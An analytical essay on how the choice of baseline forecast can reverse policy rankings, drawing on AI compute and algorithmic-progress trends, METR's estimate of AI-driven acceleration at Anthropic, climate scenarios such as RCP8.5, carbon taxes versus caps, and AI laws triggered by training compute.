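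Spending also limits how long AI compute can keep growing at 4x a year. To sustain that rate, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Even without that boost, it does not expect growth in compute to stop suddenly, since a flat budget would still add chips every year and the chips would still improve. A sensible baseline would therefore have compute growth slow around the end of the decade, unless the analyst also assumes an economic boom.

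The analyst must also decide which policies the baseline already contains. Laws in force are easier to classify than voluntary restraint. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. A current-policy baseline would leave the slowdown out because the call is not binding. A baseline meant as the best forecast might include some of it, and a law requiring the same slowdown would then appear to achieve less. The analyst also risks counting a policy twice. If a rule slowed growth during the years in the data window, the trend includes its effect, and subtracting it again would make the baseline too low.

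The last step is to give a range. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This wide range reflects the uncertainty, but an analyst needs numbers for each case to rank policies.

### Current estimates for AI

The inputs to AI are easier to measure than its capability. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, updated in November 2026, tracks chip sales and data centres. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a long-run rate for hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives the range of published estimates for algorithmic progress.

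| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 4x to 5x | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3x (doubles every 7 months) | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5x | Epoch AI |
| Computing power per dollar, AI chips | 1.3x | Epoch AI |
| Computing power per dollar, all computers over six decades | 1.5x | *From AGI to ASI* |
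| Algorithmic progress | 3x to 60x | Barnett |

The figure for training compute is less certain than it looks, because companies have published little about their largest models since early 2025. But algorithmic progress has by far the widest range, and nobody can observe it directly. Researchers infer it from how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one.

The 3x estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year. At the central rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 141 over five years. At the ends of the interval, it would fall by a factor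 of 18 or about 10,000.

Ho and colleagues returned to the question in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and estimated about 6x a year. As a check, they looked for individual models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The annual reductions in compute ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x, and they called this method quite unreliable. The 3x and 6x estimates may differ partly because the earlier study concerns pretraining, while the later one uses benchmark scores, which reinforcement learning can also raise.

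A single annual rate may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to one invention, the transformer, a network design that replaced the older LSTM. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The same study finds much smaller gains at small scale, perhaps 20x in ten years for models trained with 10^16 operations, compared with 22,000x in the 2024 estimate. So 3x a year is an average over a few large jumps, and the next jump may not come in time to sustain that rate.

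These uncertainties can change the ranking. In the earlier example, halving compute growth caused a longer delay than halving algorithmic progress if compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving. With compute growing 4x to 5x a year, one of the two estimates of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues is below the rate of compute growth (2.7x) and the other is above it (6x). On that simple model, current evidence does not show which option is better.

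The combined rate is easier to estimate than its parts. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies hardware improvement of 1.5x, spending growth of 2.5x and algorithmic progress of 3x to get 11.25x a year of effective compute, then rounds down to 10x to be cautious. Over five years, that rounding makes the total 1.8 times smaller, while using 6x for algorithms would make it 32 times larger than the unrounded figure. But errors in the parts can offset each other. For example, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations. If outsiders had assumed that those models used more compute, they would have credited compute with gains that came from better methods. Correcting that mistake would change the split between compute and methods but not measured capability, so it might affect a forecast of capability less than a ranking of compute limits against research limits.

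### Revising the inputs to a takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model shows how much a date can depend on the inputs. It simulates how investment, better chips, and research by people and AI systems increase effective compute until AI can do practically every economic task. With effective compute growing about 2.5x a year, the original version projected this full economic automation for around 2040.

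A 2025 update used newer growth figures. Training compute was growing 4x to 5x a year and algorithms were improving about 3x, for a combined rate of about 12x a year. This change alone brought the projected date of full automation forward to late 2034.

The update also changed the starting point by assuming that the best systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In the model, automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them, so crediting existing systems with more ability lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32. This change alone brought the date forward to 2032.

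Together, the two changes gave a date of late 2028. Because data centres would eventually cost too much, the update then slowed compute growth from 2025 onwards and slowed algorithmic progress half as much. The resulting scenarios put full automation in 2026 under aggressive assumptions, 2027 or 2028 under central ones and 2035 under conservative ones, with a mean of 2030.

The move from 2040 to 2030 came from both a new starting point and the jump from 2.5x to 12x, but the starting point had the larger effect when each change was made alone. It also has weaker evidence behind it. Estimates of compute growth rest on counts of chips and published training runs, whereas the share of research tasks that AI could automate in 2024 was a judgment, with a range of 1% to 10% in the update. Two baselines with identical growth rates can therefore have full automation dates that are years apart. That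 difference could determine whether a policy that takes a decade to work, such as training a new generation of safety researchers, has any effect before full automation.

### Breaks in the trend

A trend may also change while people are using it. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

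The size of such a break depends heavily on where the earlier trend begins, as a crude check using Epoch AI's published scores shows. The top score rose from 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or about 16.6 points a year. If the earlier trend starts with Megatron-Turing NLG, which scored 110.0 in late January 2022, the earlier rise was 7.9 points a year, so the rate of progress roughly doubled. If it starts with GPT-3.5, which was released less than seven weeks later and scored 118.6, the earlier rise was only 4.2 points a year, so the rate quadrupled. Epoch AI's method uses the models in between and is much less sensitive to one release, but the example shows why estimating a break requires more than two end points.

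A second, more recent possible break dates from October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and use of AI. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

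Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which falls outside the 95% interval. The interval covers the noise within one analysis, and the choice of analysis adds further uncertainty. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR could include unreleased models. A baseline that relied on public releases would have missed part of the acceleration.

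METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. The warnings reported with that guess include that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. Outsiders cannot judge the evidence for themselves because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative so that competitors would not see it.

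In informal polls, employees told METR that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR's Kwa (2026) instead tried to infer the effect from output. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa calculated that, if the code was of similar quality, coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's total output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if researchers get twice as much done, the company's models may not improve twice as fast, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

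The two breaks may compound, because METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, falls almost entirely after the break that Epoch AI found. If both findings held for the same models, progress in 2026 would be about 3.6 times as fast as in 2022 and 2023. They do not cover the same models, however, and using the factor of 1.4 for all developers would lower the estimate to about 2.7. In either case, someone who fitted a straight line in early 2024 would have needed to redraw it twice.

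### Constant rate or constant acceleration

Anyone building a baseline that continues present trends now has to decide what the trend is. The rate could stay where it is or keep rising as it has recently. A few years of data do not settle this, because a step up to a faster rate and the start of a steady acceleration look alike at first.

The cause of faster progress is a better guide to the baseline. If progress sped up because developers adopted a new method, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, the baseline should hold the new rate constant, since companies can adopt the method at scale only once. Epoch AI's two straight lines fit this account. A constant rate is a less natural assumption if the cause grows along with the trend. Better AI models speed up the research that produces still better models, so a baseline that holds the rate at its 2026 level assumes that AI systems will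 keep improving without becoming more helpful to researchers.

The growth rate of a total can rise and then level off even when each part grows at a constant rate. Todd shows in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. OpenAI was growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic 10x, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If two companies of equal size grow 3.5x and 10x a year, their combined revenue grows 6.8x in the first year, 8.3x in the second and 9.3x in the third, but it can never grow faster than 10x. An analyst who saw only the totals and extrapolated the acceleration might project 12x or 15x.

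The case for continued acceleration in AI research depends on whether something else becomes scarce. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in this conclusion. The finding gives some support for assuming another year of acceleration, but very little for assuming another five years.

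In the next table, one unit of progress is a year of progress at Anthropic's pace before October 2025. Today's rate is assumed to be 1.9 units per year, and a dangerous capability is assumed to be ten units away.

| Assumption about the rate | Progress in the next five years | Time until the capability arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to 1 | 5 years' worth | 10 years |
| Stays at 1.9 | 9.5 | 5.3 years |
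| Rises by 0.9 for one more year, then holds | 13.6 | 3.7 years |
| Rises by 0.9 every year | 20.8 | 3.1 years |
| Multiplies by 1.9 every year | 70 | 2.3 years |

The last two rows both continue the acceleration, one by adding the same amount each year and the other by multiplying by the same factor. After five years, their values differ by more than a factor of three.

This choice can reverse a policy ranking. Suppose a government can either adopt an emergency cap that delays the capability by one year or pursue a treaty that takes four years to negotiate and then halves the pace of progress. If the rate stays at 1.9, the treaty takes effect with 2.4 years' worth of progress left and delays the capability by about 1.3 years, so the treaty ranks first. In the last three rows of the table, the capability arrives before the treaty does, so the cap ranks first. The two options tie if the rate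 rises by only about 0.04 a year, less than a twentieth of the rise that METR's estimate implies for the past year, and any faster rise puts the cap first.

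## What climate and energy policy shows

Climate analysts have argued about baselines for more than thirty years. Their projections run for a century, so small differences in assumptions have time to grow. They have argued mostly about how much climate policies cost, but several studies also show when the ranking of policies changes.

### The case against a single baseline

In the mid-1990s, analysts usually compared several policies with a single projection of a future without climate policy. Hourcade and Robinson (1996), in *Mitigating Factors*, argued that this can mislead badly over long periods. Emissions then depend on how cities spread, what people buy and which industries grow, and people decide these things for reasons that have little to do with climate. The choices also reinforce themselves. A sprawling city designed around the car is hard to convert to trains and bicycles. Carmakers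 are unlikely to develop three new kinds of engine at once, so the first to attract serious research money can shut out the others. An average of such futures may therefore be impossible.

Hourcade and Robinson therefore wanted several baselines, each with its own pattern of development, instead of high, medium and low versions of one. They argued that a cost estimate is meaningful only for changes from a particular baseline. If the climate debate had begun in 1973, just before France launched its nuclear programme, nuclear power would have been a way to cut emissions against a baseline without the programme, and its cost could have counted as a cost of climate policy. Against a baseline with the programme, emissions would have been lower, but a further cut of 20% would have cost far more. Nuclear power might have ranked first among French policies under the first baseline, but it would have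 been left out of the ranking under the second because the baseline already included it.

They also thought that assumptions mattered more than the type of model. Economy-wide models tended to estimate high costs for emission cuts, while engineering models estimated low ones. But an economy-wide model could put the cost of a 15–30% cut near or below zero if its user assumed that energy use per unit of output fell 2% a year on its own and that firms could easily replace fuel with labour and capital.

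The IPCC's *Multiple Baseline Scenarios*, part of its 2001 assessment, took up much of this argument. It recommends using several baselines, especially for developing countries, which have yet to build most of their infrastructure. It adds that emissions can differ more between two baselines than between a baseline and its own policy case. The IPCC's *Importance of Baselines* helps explain why by splitting emissions per unit of GDP into two ratios, emissions per unit of energy and energy per unit of GDP. If two baselines have the same GDP, but both ratios fall 0.5% a year in one and 1.5% a year in the other, their emissions differ by a factor of about 7.5 after a century.

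The IPCC had one baseline in 1990 and six in both 1992 and 2000. In a master's thesis, *Why six baseline scenarios?*, Girod (2006) investigated the increase by interviewing the scenarios' authors, reading archived review comments and comparing the set with 75 other baselines. Girod found no new science behind the increase. The first draft of the 1992 set had a central scenario, and the authors added others when governments asked for them. In 2000, the final meeting with governments raised the recommended minimum from four to six. Some of the low-emission baselines also assumed sustainability policies that a stricter definition would have excluded. These findings are a fair criticism of how the IPCC chose its six baselines, but they do not rebut Hourcade and Robinson's argument for several baselines, which applied just as well in 1990.

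### The dispute over RCP8.5

RCP8.5 is the highest of the four Representative Concentration Pathways, the greenhouse gas projections that climate modellers used in the early 2010s. The 8.5 is the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that RCP8.5 would bring 4.9°C of warming by 2100. Because RCP8.5 included no climate policy, many researchers labelled it business as usual, and readers could easily take it for the expected future.

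Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, asked researchers to stop presenting RCP8.5, a worst-case emissions pathway, as the most likely outcome. The pathway required about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, while existing policies pointed to roughly 3°C of warming. They did not object to studying it as an extreme risk.

Some replies addressed how people would use the argument. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that a Wall Street Journal op-ed dismissing the need for rapid cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought this would settle little of substance.

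Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the pathway on the grounds that its cumulative emissions were within 1% of the historical total and that it was the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. According to their *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), Hausfather and Peters objected that lower pathways fitted fossil-fuel emissions better. The two claims could both be right, because Schwalm and colleagues counted all carbon dioxide, including emissions from land use, and compared RCP8.5 only with the other pathways of its generation. But a good match to past totals is weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways start from the same history and separate mostly later.

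The scenario developers have since moved towards Hausfather and Peters's position. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment and judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, have become implausible. They cite the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They also call plausibility a subjective judgment and give no probabilities.

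The new set of scenarios has no baseline without climate policy. Its high scenario assumes that governments roll back existing policies, and its medium scenario freezes policies at their 2025 level. Hausfather estimates warming in 2100 at 3.3°C in the high scenario and 2.9°C in the medium one. He attributes only about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the current-policy path to real progress, and the rest to SSP5-8.5 never having been likely.

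Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, presents the change to a lower top scenario as a retreat by the scenario developers, but the change does not rule out extreme warming. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* warns that more than 4°C is still possible, and Hausfather estimates a one-in-four chance that warming will exceed 4°C by 2150 under the medium scenario.

For policies that cut emissions, replacing the old benchmark mostly changes the size of the apparent effect. Two of the new scenarios end the century at 1.8°C and 2.3°C of warming. They avoid 2.9°C and 2.4°C compared with SSP5-8.5, for which Hausfather now calculates 4.7°C, and 1.1°C and 0.6°C compared with the medium scenario. The stricter path avoids 0.5°C more in both comparisons because changing the benchmark shifts both results by the same amount.

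Rankings of plans to adapt to warming are more sensitive to the choice of baseline. Suppose a city can build a low sea wall, or spend $5 billion more on a high one that prevents an extra $10 billion of damage only if warming passes 4°C. A planner who takes RCP8.5 as the expected future would build the high wall, while one who takes the medium scenario as certain would build the low one. A planner who cares only about expected cost would build the high wall if the probability of passing 4°C were above 50%, but neither scenario includes an estimate of that probability.

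### Matching the reference to the question

*The appropriate use of reference scenarios in mitigation analysis* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2020) proposes that analysts choose the reference scenario to suit the decision at hand. A government that has fixed its target in law, as the UK has with net zero by 2050, needs to compare ways of reaching it, so the natural reference is a central scenario that also reaches the target. Comparing the plans with a current-policy scenario as well leaves their order unchanged but can show the scale of the effort. A £20 billion difference between two plans, for example, looks less important if both need £200 billion more investment than current policy.

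A government deciding how ambitious to be should start from its existing commitments. Grant and colleagues reserve the no-policy baseline mainly for judging what past policies have achieved. A UN report used a no-policy baseline to estimate that existing policies would lower global emissions in 2030 by only about 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Grant and colleagues' most serious complaint about no-policy baselines is that many leave out the economic damage from climate change. One reaches 5°C of warming without any loss of output. This omission could affect a ranking that compares doing nothing with a strict policy. It favors doing nothing, because more damage is left out for that option. Comparing plans that all reach the same temperature largely avoids the problem. Grant and colleagues would also abandon the term "business as usual", because every plausible future now involves large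 disruption, from either climate policy or climate change.

The International Energy Agency has moved partly in the other direction. For several years its outlooks relied on a Stated Policies Scenario, which also counts measures announced but not yet adopted. Its *World Energy Outlook 2025* brought back a Current Policies Scenario, which leaves those measures out. Oil demand keeps growing to about 113 million barrels a day in 2050 under current policies, but levels off around 2030 under stated ones. An investor choosing between a new oil field and a wind farm could rank them differently under the two scenarios, because the oil field's return depends much more on future oil demand.

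### Which technologies come first

The most direct evidence on rankings comes from *IIASA Greenhouse Gas Initiative (GGI) Long-term Emissions and Climate Stabilization Scenarios* (Riahi, Grübler and Nakicenovic, 2006), a study at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. Its three baselines include no explicit climate policy. In A2r, population grows quickly, technology spreads slowly and the world relies on coal. In B1, population stays lower and efficient technology spreads fast. B2 lies between them. The study added limits on greenhouse gases, from 480 to 1,390 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide equivalent, to make 11 policy scenarios, and used a model to find a low-cost way to meet each limit.

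The only limit that all three baselines share is 670 ppm. Meeting it requires the world to avoid about 160 billion tonnes of carbon over the century in B1 and more than 1,500 billion in A2r. This adds about $0.2 trillion to the discounted cost of the energy system in B1 and $7.4 trillion in A2r. Even the much stricter limit of 480 ppm adds only $3.7 trillion in B1. The model could not get below 670 ppm in A2r.

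The leading technologies also change with the baseline. At 670 ppm, most of the reduction comes from renewable energy in B1, but from energy saving, nuclear power, biomass and lower methane emissions in A2r. Riahi and colleagues scored each technology by dividing its smallest contribution across the baselines by its largest, using the strictest limit the model could meet under each baseline. A score near 1 means the contribution hardly varies. Nuclear power scores 0.1 because it avoids about 300 billion tonnes in A2r and 35 billion in B1. Biomass scores 0.7, partly because it can replace coal in power stations or oil in vehicles.

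These scores mix the effect of the baseline with the effect of the target, since the strictest limit is 670 ppm in A2r and 480 ppm in B1. They also measure only what a technology adds to the baseline. Energy saving looks unreliable because B1 already includes most of it, but Riahi and colleagues warn against concluding that it is a poor choice. Nuclear power, by contrast, scores low because it really is less attractive in B1, which assumes costs that favor renewables.

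Both ends of the range are also open to dispute. A2r later became the basis for RCP8.5, and B1 is a revision of a scenario that Girod considered closer to a policy scenario than to a baseline. With less extreme baselines, the contributions would probably vary less.

The ranking of whole sectors was much more stable. Energy and industry provided more than 80% of the reductions in every case, and farming and forestry together provided between 10% and 17%. A government could therefore have decided to concentrate on energy without knowing which baseline was right, but it would have needed to know that to pick the best energy technology.

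Burton and colleagues compared packages of policies instead of technologies. They ran their model of the power sector 500 times, varying 15 technical and economic inputs and 15 policy settings, and used the results to train a fast statistical approximation of the model. This let them test each policy scenario on 20,000 combinations of the remaining inputs. They set three targets for India in 2030: a renewable share of 55%, power-sector emissions below 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and an average generating cost of at most $68 per gigajoule.

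The speed of building plants and connecting them to the grid mattered most. When both were slow, hardly any package met the targets for emissions or renewables. When both were fast, packages that restricted new fossil-fuel plants did best on those two targets, even under different assumptions about demand and interest rates. Packages that combined subsidies with a carbon price but lacked such restrictions met the two targets in more than 60% of runs only when demand and discount rates were low and solar and wind farms didn't depress their own selling prices much by all generating at the same time.

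The packages ranked differently on the cost target. Every package with a carbon price missed it in every run, while subsidies combined with restrictions on fossil fuels met it most often. Burton and colleagues took the $68 limit from their model's projection for 2030 under current policy, so the limit depended on the baseline. A higher baseline cost would have raised the limit, and some of the carbon-price packages might then have met it. The percentages are also not probabilities of success, because the samples gave equal weight to every value in ranges that the researchers had chosen.

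The choice of baseline can also change the assessment of a single fuel. *Baseline effects on carbon footprints of biofuels* (2012) calculates the carbon footprint of a wood-fired power plant with four types of baseline, and finds that the choice of type affects the result more than the plant's efficiency or the forest's growth rate does. One type is to use no baseline, which the study rejects. The other three compare the wood with a fixed reference point, the fossil fuel it replaces, or what would otherwise have happened to the wood, such as staying in a growing forest.

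An invented example shows how the choice of baseline could reverse a ranking. A plant burns wood that releases 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the forest that supplies it absorbs the same amount, so the forest's store of carbon stays constant. Measured against that constant store, the plant's footprint is zero. But if nobody had cut the trees, the forest would have absorbed a net 60,000 tonnes a year, and measured against that future the footprint is 60,000 tonnes. A gas plant with the same output that emits 45,000 tonnes a year would rank behind the wood plant in the first comparison and ahead of it in the second, because changing the baseline changes only the wood plant's footprint.

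### Taxes and caps

Baselines also matter for the choice between a carbon tax and a cap on emissions. A tax fixes the price of emissions but not their quantity, and a cap does the reverse. If the government knew the baseline and the costs exactly, it could get the same result from either. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which one does better when the government does not know the costs. Uncertain baseline emissions create the same problem, because the cost of meeting a cap depends on how far emissions have to fall.

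Suppose a country expects to emit 100 million tonnes a year without a policy. The first tonne it cuts costs almost nothing, and each million tonnes cut raises the cost of cutting the next tonne by $3. One more tonne of emissions does $60 of damage when emissions are 80 million tonnes, and this figure rises by $1 with each additional million. If the forecast is right, the best level is 80 million tonnes, because after 20 million tonnes of cuts, cutting one more tonne would cost $60, the same as the damage it would prevent. The government can reach that level with a cap of 80 million tonnes or a tax of $60 a tonne.

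If baseline emissions turn out to be 120 million tonnes, the ideal level is 95 million, where cutting another tonne would cost $75 and prevent $75 of damage. The cap is too strict because it still forces emissions down to 80 million, at a cost of $120 for the last tonne cut. The tax is slightly too lax because firms still cut 20 million tonnes and emit 100 million. Compared with the ideal, the loss is $450 million under the cap and $50 million under the tax. Each policy's loss is the same if the baseline turns out to be 80 million.

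In general, let c be the rate at which the marginal cost of cutting emissions rises, b the rate at which marginal damage rises, and σ the standard deviation of baseline emissions. With straight-line costs and damages, and a tax and cap that are both right for the expected baseline,

expected advantage of the tax = ½ × (c − b) × σ²

In the example this is ½ × (3 − 1) × 20², or $400 million a year. Which instrument is better depends on the slopes. The tax is better if costs rise faster than damages, and the cap is better if damages rise faster. The variance of the baseline affects only the size of the advantage, so doubling the standard deviation makes the tax's advantage four times as large but does not reverse it. A biased forecast also changes only the size of the advantage. If the true average baseline differs from the forecast by m, σ² + m² replaces σ² in the formula and the ranking stays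 the same.

Economists often use this result to argue for a carbon tax. Carbon dioxide accumulates over many decades, so one year's emissions barely change the damage done by the next tonne, and b is small. Someone who thinks warming is close to a dangerous threshold would expect damage to rise steeply and might prefer a cap.

The result also assumes that whatever raises the baseline does not shift the damage curve. Robert Stavins showed in a 1996 paper on correlated uncertainty that the ranking can reverse if this assumption fails. Rapid economic growth, for instance, might raise emissions and also expose more people and property to harm. In the example, the tax loses its advantage if a boom that adds 20 million tonnes to the baseline also adds $20 to the damage from each tonne, and a slump lowers both by the same amounts. If the change in damage is more than $20 per tonne, the cap is better.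 A forecast of emissions alone would not reveal this correlation, even if its error bars were accurate.

### Absolute and intensity caps

An intensity cap limits emissions per unit of GDP, so the permitted total rises and falls with the economy. China and India have made climate pledges in this form. Denny Ellerman and Ian Sue Wing pointed out in *Absolute versus Intensity-Based Emission Caps* (2003) that an intensity cap is equivalent to an absolute cap when future GDP and emissions are known. When they are uncertain, the two caps differ, and the variance of the baseline can determine which one ranks higher.

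An intensity cap helps if emissions and GDP tend to be high together, since it loosens when the absolute cap would be too strict. But it also changes with swings in GDP that are unrelated to emissions. In the same example, suppose the intensity cap permits 80 million tonnes at the expected GDP, and GDP has a standard deviation of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 with baseline emissions. The next table gives the average annual loss compared with the ideal level of emissions.

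| Standard deviation of baseline emissions | Tax | Absolute cap | Intensity cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | $3 million | $28 million | $96 million |
| 20 million tonnes | $50 million | $450 million | $338 million |

The tax is best in both rows, as it must be given the slopes, but the ranking of the two caps reverses. When baseline emissions are fairly predictable, an absolute cap is already close to the ideal, and the intensity cap mostly adds noise from GDP. When they are unpredictable, the link to GDP corrects more error than it introduces. The ranking switches when the standard deviation of baseline emissions is about 10.7 million tonnes.

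The slopes still affect where that point lies. If marginal damage rose by $3 per million tonnes instead of $1, the ideal emissions level would change less with the baseline, and the switching value would rise to 16 million tonnes. A stronger correlation between GDP and emissions would lower it. Two analysts with the same central forecast could therefore recommend different caps because one forecast has wider error bars, or because they disagree about how closely emissions follow the economy.

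Richard Newell and William Pizer derived the general condition in *Indexed Regulation* (2008) and applied it to the 19 largest emitters. A cap tied to GDP did better than a fixed cap for about half of them, including the United States and China. A carbon price did better than both kinds of cap in all 19.

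## Rules triggered by training compute

Legislators have so far used training compute to decide which AI models and companies must meet duties such as safety testing and incident reporting. A developer adds up the operations used to train a model, and the duties apply if the total is above a set number. This is milder than an emissions cap, which limits the quantity it measures. Lawmakers could use other triggers, and which trigger ranks first depends partly on where future gains in capability come from.

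### The laws in force

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations has applied since August 2025. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model as capable as those above it, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It has two tests, described in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety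 framework and regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments. The operation count includes fine-tuning and later modifications, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, so a model can exceed the threshold after its original training ends.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The federal government has no training-compute threshold in force. In 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

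The compute thresholds in the EU Act and SB 53 each suit a particular trend, though neither law contains a forecast. When EU legislators drafted the Act, pretraining took up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a more capable model, according to a joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. On that trend, the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would mark a fairly steady level of capability. SB 53 uses 10^26, the same threshold as the revoked executive order of 2023. No known model had reached it when that order came out, and the first to do so in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. This threshold suits a future in which the most capable models always use more than 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler warned in 2024 that algorithmic progress could weaken the link between a fixed compute threshold and a level of risk.

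### How many models will qualify

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models the thresholds will cover. They project the total compute that developers will spend on training each year and divide it among models of different sizes, using past data on the share that goes to the biggest runs. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% intervals). They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year.

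A compute threshold can also be set relative to the largest training run to date instead of at a fixed number of operations. One version covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. If the largest run used 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26, and a later run of 5 × 10^27 would raise it to 5 × 10^26. The median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator's workload would hardly grow.

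Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on six inputs. Three vary between scenarios: investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models a year, and how many of those come within a factor of ten of the largest run. The other three are uncertain but follow the same assumptions in every scenario: how much computing power a dollar buys, how long training lasts, and how compute has been distributed across models in the past.

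| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

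The two forecasts agree fairly well. If Epoch AI's median count grows at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it reaches about 120 at the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's interval. On the same assumption, the conservative and aggressive scenarios give about 33 and 280. This range is wider than Kumar and Manning's interval, but scenarios are not probability intervals.

Epoch AI counts only notable models. It knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them were notable. It also counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3, count as one model. A regulator who counted every released variant would get a higher number. Epoch AI also expects to miss many models far below the frontier.

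The relative threshold may be less stable than Kumar and Manning's medians suggest. Epoch AI's scenarios for the number of models near the frontier in 2030 differ by a factor of about 19, compared with about 9 for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. A relative rule keeps the number of covered models from growing with compute, but that number still depends on how many companies can afford to compete at the frontier, which is also uncertain.

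These forecasts are mainly about the burden of a rule, since you can't tell from the number of models above a threshold how many dangerous ones fall below it. Epoch AI's conservative scenario has few models above 10^26 FLOP because disappointing progress discourages investment. The number could also be low because developers have learned to build very capable models with less compute, in which case the rule might miss dangerous models.

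### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic said that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some used far fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute.

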